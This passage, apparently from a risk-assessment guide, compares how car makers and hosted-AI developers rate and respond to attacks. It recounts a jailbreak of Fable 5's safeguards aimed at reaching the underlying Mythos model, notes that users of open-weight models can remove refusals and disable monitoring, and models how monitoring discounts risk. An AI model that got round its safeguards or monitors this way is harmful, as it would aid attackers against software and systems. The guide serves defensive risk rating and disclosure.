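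A jailbreak scale could repeat the mistake, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model with free access to a company's production systems than against a customer-service chatbot. The problem is smaller for the developer of a hosted model, because it can search its logs to see whether people are using the jailbreak. A business that builds a product on the model has less information, and it needs to work out what its version of the model can access and whom a jailbroken model could harm. It therefore has to define an item and its damage scenarios, as in a TARA.

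## Responding to an attack and revising its rating

Once defenders learn of an attack, they can limit its harm or make it harder to repeat, and either change makes the old rating wrong. Car makers and AI developers respond in different ways, which vary in speed, in how many targets they protect and in how much they burden other users.

### What car makers can do

Under UNECE Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer must keep its risk assessment current and check whether its security measures still work against new threats. Its monitoring must be continual, cover vehicles already on the road, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. The manufacturer must also mitigate any threat that needs a response, and do so within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't specify in days or weeks.

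Forged network messages are easier to detect from logs than stickers on road signs are. If perception misses an altered stop sign, the log looks like one from a road with no sign. To notice the attack, the manufacturer would have to compare the log with a map or with reports from other cars that passed the same place.

The quickest remedy in Case A is for whoever maintains the road to remove the sticker. This protects every brand of car at that junction, but a follower can print another copy. A software update protects cars at every junction, but only if they install it. The manufacturer must also notify the approval authority of any change that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity, and the authority may ask for further tests. The Vehicle Certification Agency explains that a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates.

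The United States doesn't apply these regulations, but a recall there of Waymo's driverless taxis, for a fault rather than an attack, shows how long a response can take. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA, seven of the cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It began updating the software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new version. The repair took six weeks even though Waymo owned all the affected vehicles and had no other owners to contact.

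The update reached the whole fleet but didn't end the problem. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after more of them drove into work zones, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reports that further recalls followed. A team should therefore lower a rating only after tests show that an update works, not as soon as every car has it.

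### What developers of hosted models can do

The developer of a hosted model can add a classifier, ban accounts, require identity checks or withdraw the model. The times for Fable 5 in the table come from the case described below.

| Response | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a sticker | Depends on when someone notices it | Every car at one junction | Almost none |
| Update a car's software | Six weeks for Waymo | Every car that installs it | May cause new errors |
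| Restrict a driving feature | One day for Waymo | Every car the company can control remotely | Riders or owners lose the feature |
| Add a classifier | Less than three weeks for Fable 5 | Every user of the hosted model | Blocks more legitimate requests |
| Ban an account | Can be immediate once the developer detects misuse | One account | Mistaken bans; the attacker may open another account |
| Require identity checks | Slow to introduce | Every user who needs the restricted functions | Less privacy; excludes people who can't prove who they are |
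| Withdraw the model | Less than five hours for Fable 5 | Every user | Stops all legitimate use |

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners received it, for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

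Accounts of Friday, 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. With suitable identity checks already in place, the company might have been able to keep the models available to US citizens.

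Government officials regarded Mythos, the model behind the safeguards, as a national security threat and told Axios that no other model met that standard. Restricting Mythos 5 would achieve little if people could reach its abilities through Fable 5. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

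Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow. By its account, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws, and the demonstration found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and Anthropic's later tests of weaker models supported this. The company also objected to the precedent, arguing that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases.

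Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, reviewed Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that the researchers were trying to get past the safeguards to the underlying Mythos model. Their prompts produced test scripts that someone could develop into exploit code, but they had tried the technique only on known vulnerabilities and on code they had planted flaws in. She called the controls a "regulatory overreaction" and said defenders need to use AI models in exactly this way.

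Her review supports Anthropic's description of what the report demonstrated. It doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because tests on known and planted flaws can't show whether the same prompts would find new flaws in real software. For rating purposes, the report is evidence of a narrow jailbreak with little capability gain, not of the universal jailbreak in Case B.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted a drawback like this, saying that nobody could stop the technique without making models worse at finding bugs.

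The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards before the controls ended, according to the Miami Herald. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to search for and fix security risks, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use.

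The 99% figure can go into the repaired feasibility scale. If an attack needs 100 successful requests and the developer closes an account after 20 failures, a method that works 1% of the time uses up about 495 accounts, so its reuse rating is low. That rating covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so the team also has to test variations that a follower might try.

### Models that nobody can recall

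None of the developer's responses works on a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute explains that users of open-weight models can remove trained refusals and disable any separate monitoring model. The developer can't patch a jailbreak in a downloaded copy because it doesn't host that copy. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. A company that hosts a copy can monitor its own customers, but an attacker can run another copy privately.

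A team should therefore rate the feasibility of misusing an open-weight model as high. Neither account bans nor later fixes can justify a lower rating. Potential victims can still reduce the harm by protecting themselves, for example by repairing the software flaws that the model can find. Developers may also be able to leave certain harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. That protection would stay in every copy, but the institute says it is unclear how well it works in practice.

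Car regulators have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A manufacturer's duties under UN Regulation No. 155 continue until the last vehicle of a type is off the road. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked what should happen when a manufacturer goes out of business and can't meet such duties. Any weaknesses in its cars would remain, but authorities could trace the cars through registrations, which downloaded models don't have.

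Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted model's rating stays valid. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports CAISI's finding that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a jailbreak that gives attackers a new ability today may add little after about eight months. Victims will still be in danger, because attackers will be able to get the same help from open-weight models. Until then, strong safeguards on hosted models give defenders time to prepare.

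### Adding detection to the risk formula

The standard's risk formula has no term for how likely defenders are to notice an attack. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed propose adding one. They found that five simulated attacks on a lane-keeping system all had a risk value of 5.

In four crude attacks, the attacker withholds a sensor's messages, sends random values, replays old readings or freezes the current one. In the fifth, the attacker records normal message traffic, uses it to predict the next reading of the car's position in its lane, and sends that prediction plus a small error that gradually grows. The car corrects for the false reading and steers 1.25 meters off its intended path and out of its lane.

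Seven monitors watched for the attacks, each set to flag about 1% of normal samples. The adjusted formula is

$$R_{\text{det}} = 1 + I \cdot F \cdot E$$

where $E$ is the share of attack samples that the best monitor misses.

| Attack | Standard risk value | $E$ | Adjusted risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual false readings | 5 | 0.98 | 4.91 |
| Frozen reading | 5 | 0.34 | 2.35 |
| Replayed readings | 5 | 0.21 | 1.83 |
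| Random readings | 5 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Withheld messages | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The gradual attack keeps almost all of its value, while the others lose more than half. These were attacks on the car's internal network, so the figures don't cover sticker attacks. The adjustment isn't part of ISO/SAE 21434, and a team that uses it should report both the original and adjusted values.

The discount for detection is justified only if the car responds to the alarm in time to prevent harm, for example by slowing down or switching to another sensor. In the simulation, the frozen reading sent the car about 64 meters off its path even though the best monitor flagged two-thirds of the samples. $E$ also isn't the chance that an attack goes unnoticed, because a monitor that flags two-thirds of the samples would probably reveal the attack almost at once. But at 1,000 samples per second, a 1% false-alarm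 rate produces about ten false flags every second, so a real car would have to wait for a cluster of flags before reacting.

### When monitoring an AI service lowers the risk

Timing matters at least as much for a hosted model, because the developer can't take back an answer. A classifier that blocks a harmful request in time prevents the harm, but the feasibility rating already reflects blocked requests, so a second discount would count the classifier twice. Monitoring that finds misuse afterwards can prevent only the rest of the attack.

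Suppose an attack takes $n$ exchanges with the model and the monitor flags each one with an independent probability $d$. After the first flag, the attacker completes $k$ exchanges, including the flagged one, before the developer stops them. If $k$ is no larger than $n$, the chance that the attacker finishes is

$$E = (1-d)^{n-k}$$

The table uses this as $E$ in the adjusted formula, with $d$ set to 5% and a standard risk value of 5. The numbers are invented.

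| Attack and response | $n$ | $k$ | $E$ | Adjusted risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer, then a ban | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Long attack, ban straight after the flagged exchange | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Long attack, slower ban | 100 | 60 | 0.13 | 1.51 |
| Long attack, review only after it ends | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The discount is therefore reasonable when the harm takes many exchanges, the developer acts well before the last one, and a ban stops the attacker. An attacker who can continue from another account keeps the earlier answers, so the team should count the extra account in the reuse rating instead of applying the discount.

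An attack can also do some of its harm before it is complete. Anthropic detected a 2025 espionage campaign through monitoring, but the operators still broke into a few of their roughly 30 targets. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Those records can help stop a method from being used again, but they don't reduce the harm from an attack that has already succeeded.

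### Reporting an attack without helping followers

Publishing an attack lets other companies test for it and customers judge their exposure, but it also gives copycat attackers the method. The traditional compromise in software security is an embargo: the researcher tells the affected company privately, then waits, usually a few months, before publishing. This suits a hosted model because a fix can reach every user before publication. It works less well for cars that update slowly, and not at all for downloaded models. For those, researchers can describe the weakness in general terms and withhold the working method.

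An embargo also requires someone to receive the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper report that in October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

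Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs for chemical and biological jailbreaks must sign nondisclosure agreements that can remain in force after the weakness is fixed. These agreements keep the method from people who would copy it, but they may also prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require such an agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

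Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish and report how long each fix took. CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities similarly since 1988. In the Fable 5 case, a clearinghouse might have given Anthropic and the government the same written evidence from the start. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time of the suspension.

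During an embargo, the team knows that a working method exists, so it should already use the follower's feasibility rating. Waiting for publication would leave the rating too low while the company decides how urgently to fix the problem.

### Events that should reopen a rating

A team should record the model or software version, the date and the assumptions behind each rating. It should then review the rating when any of these things happens:

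- Someone reports or publishes a working method, or releases a tool that automates one. The team should use the follower's rating until tests show that a fix works.
- The company changes the AI model, the perception software or a safeguard. Test results for the old version may no longer apply.
- A fix goes live. The team should test variations of the attack as well as the original.
- The product gains an ability, such as reading text on road signs or acting on a customer's live systems. This may add new damage scenarios.
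- The developer changes who can use the model or what checks they must pass. The attacker model may need new entries.
- Monitoring covers less, or staff take longer to respond to alarms. Any discount for detection needs new evidence.
- A model's weights become public, through release or theft. Feasibility becomes high and stays there.
- Another available tool can do the same harm. The capability gain falls, but the harm to each victim doesn't.
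- An incident or near miss occurs, even without an attacker. A mistake that a car makes by accident may be one that someone can cause on purpose.
- The manufacturer ends support or goes out of business, so nobody is left to monitor the product or fix it.
- A scheduled review is due. Once a year would match the minimum reporting interval in UN Regulation No. 155, but a hosted model probably needs a review every few months.
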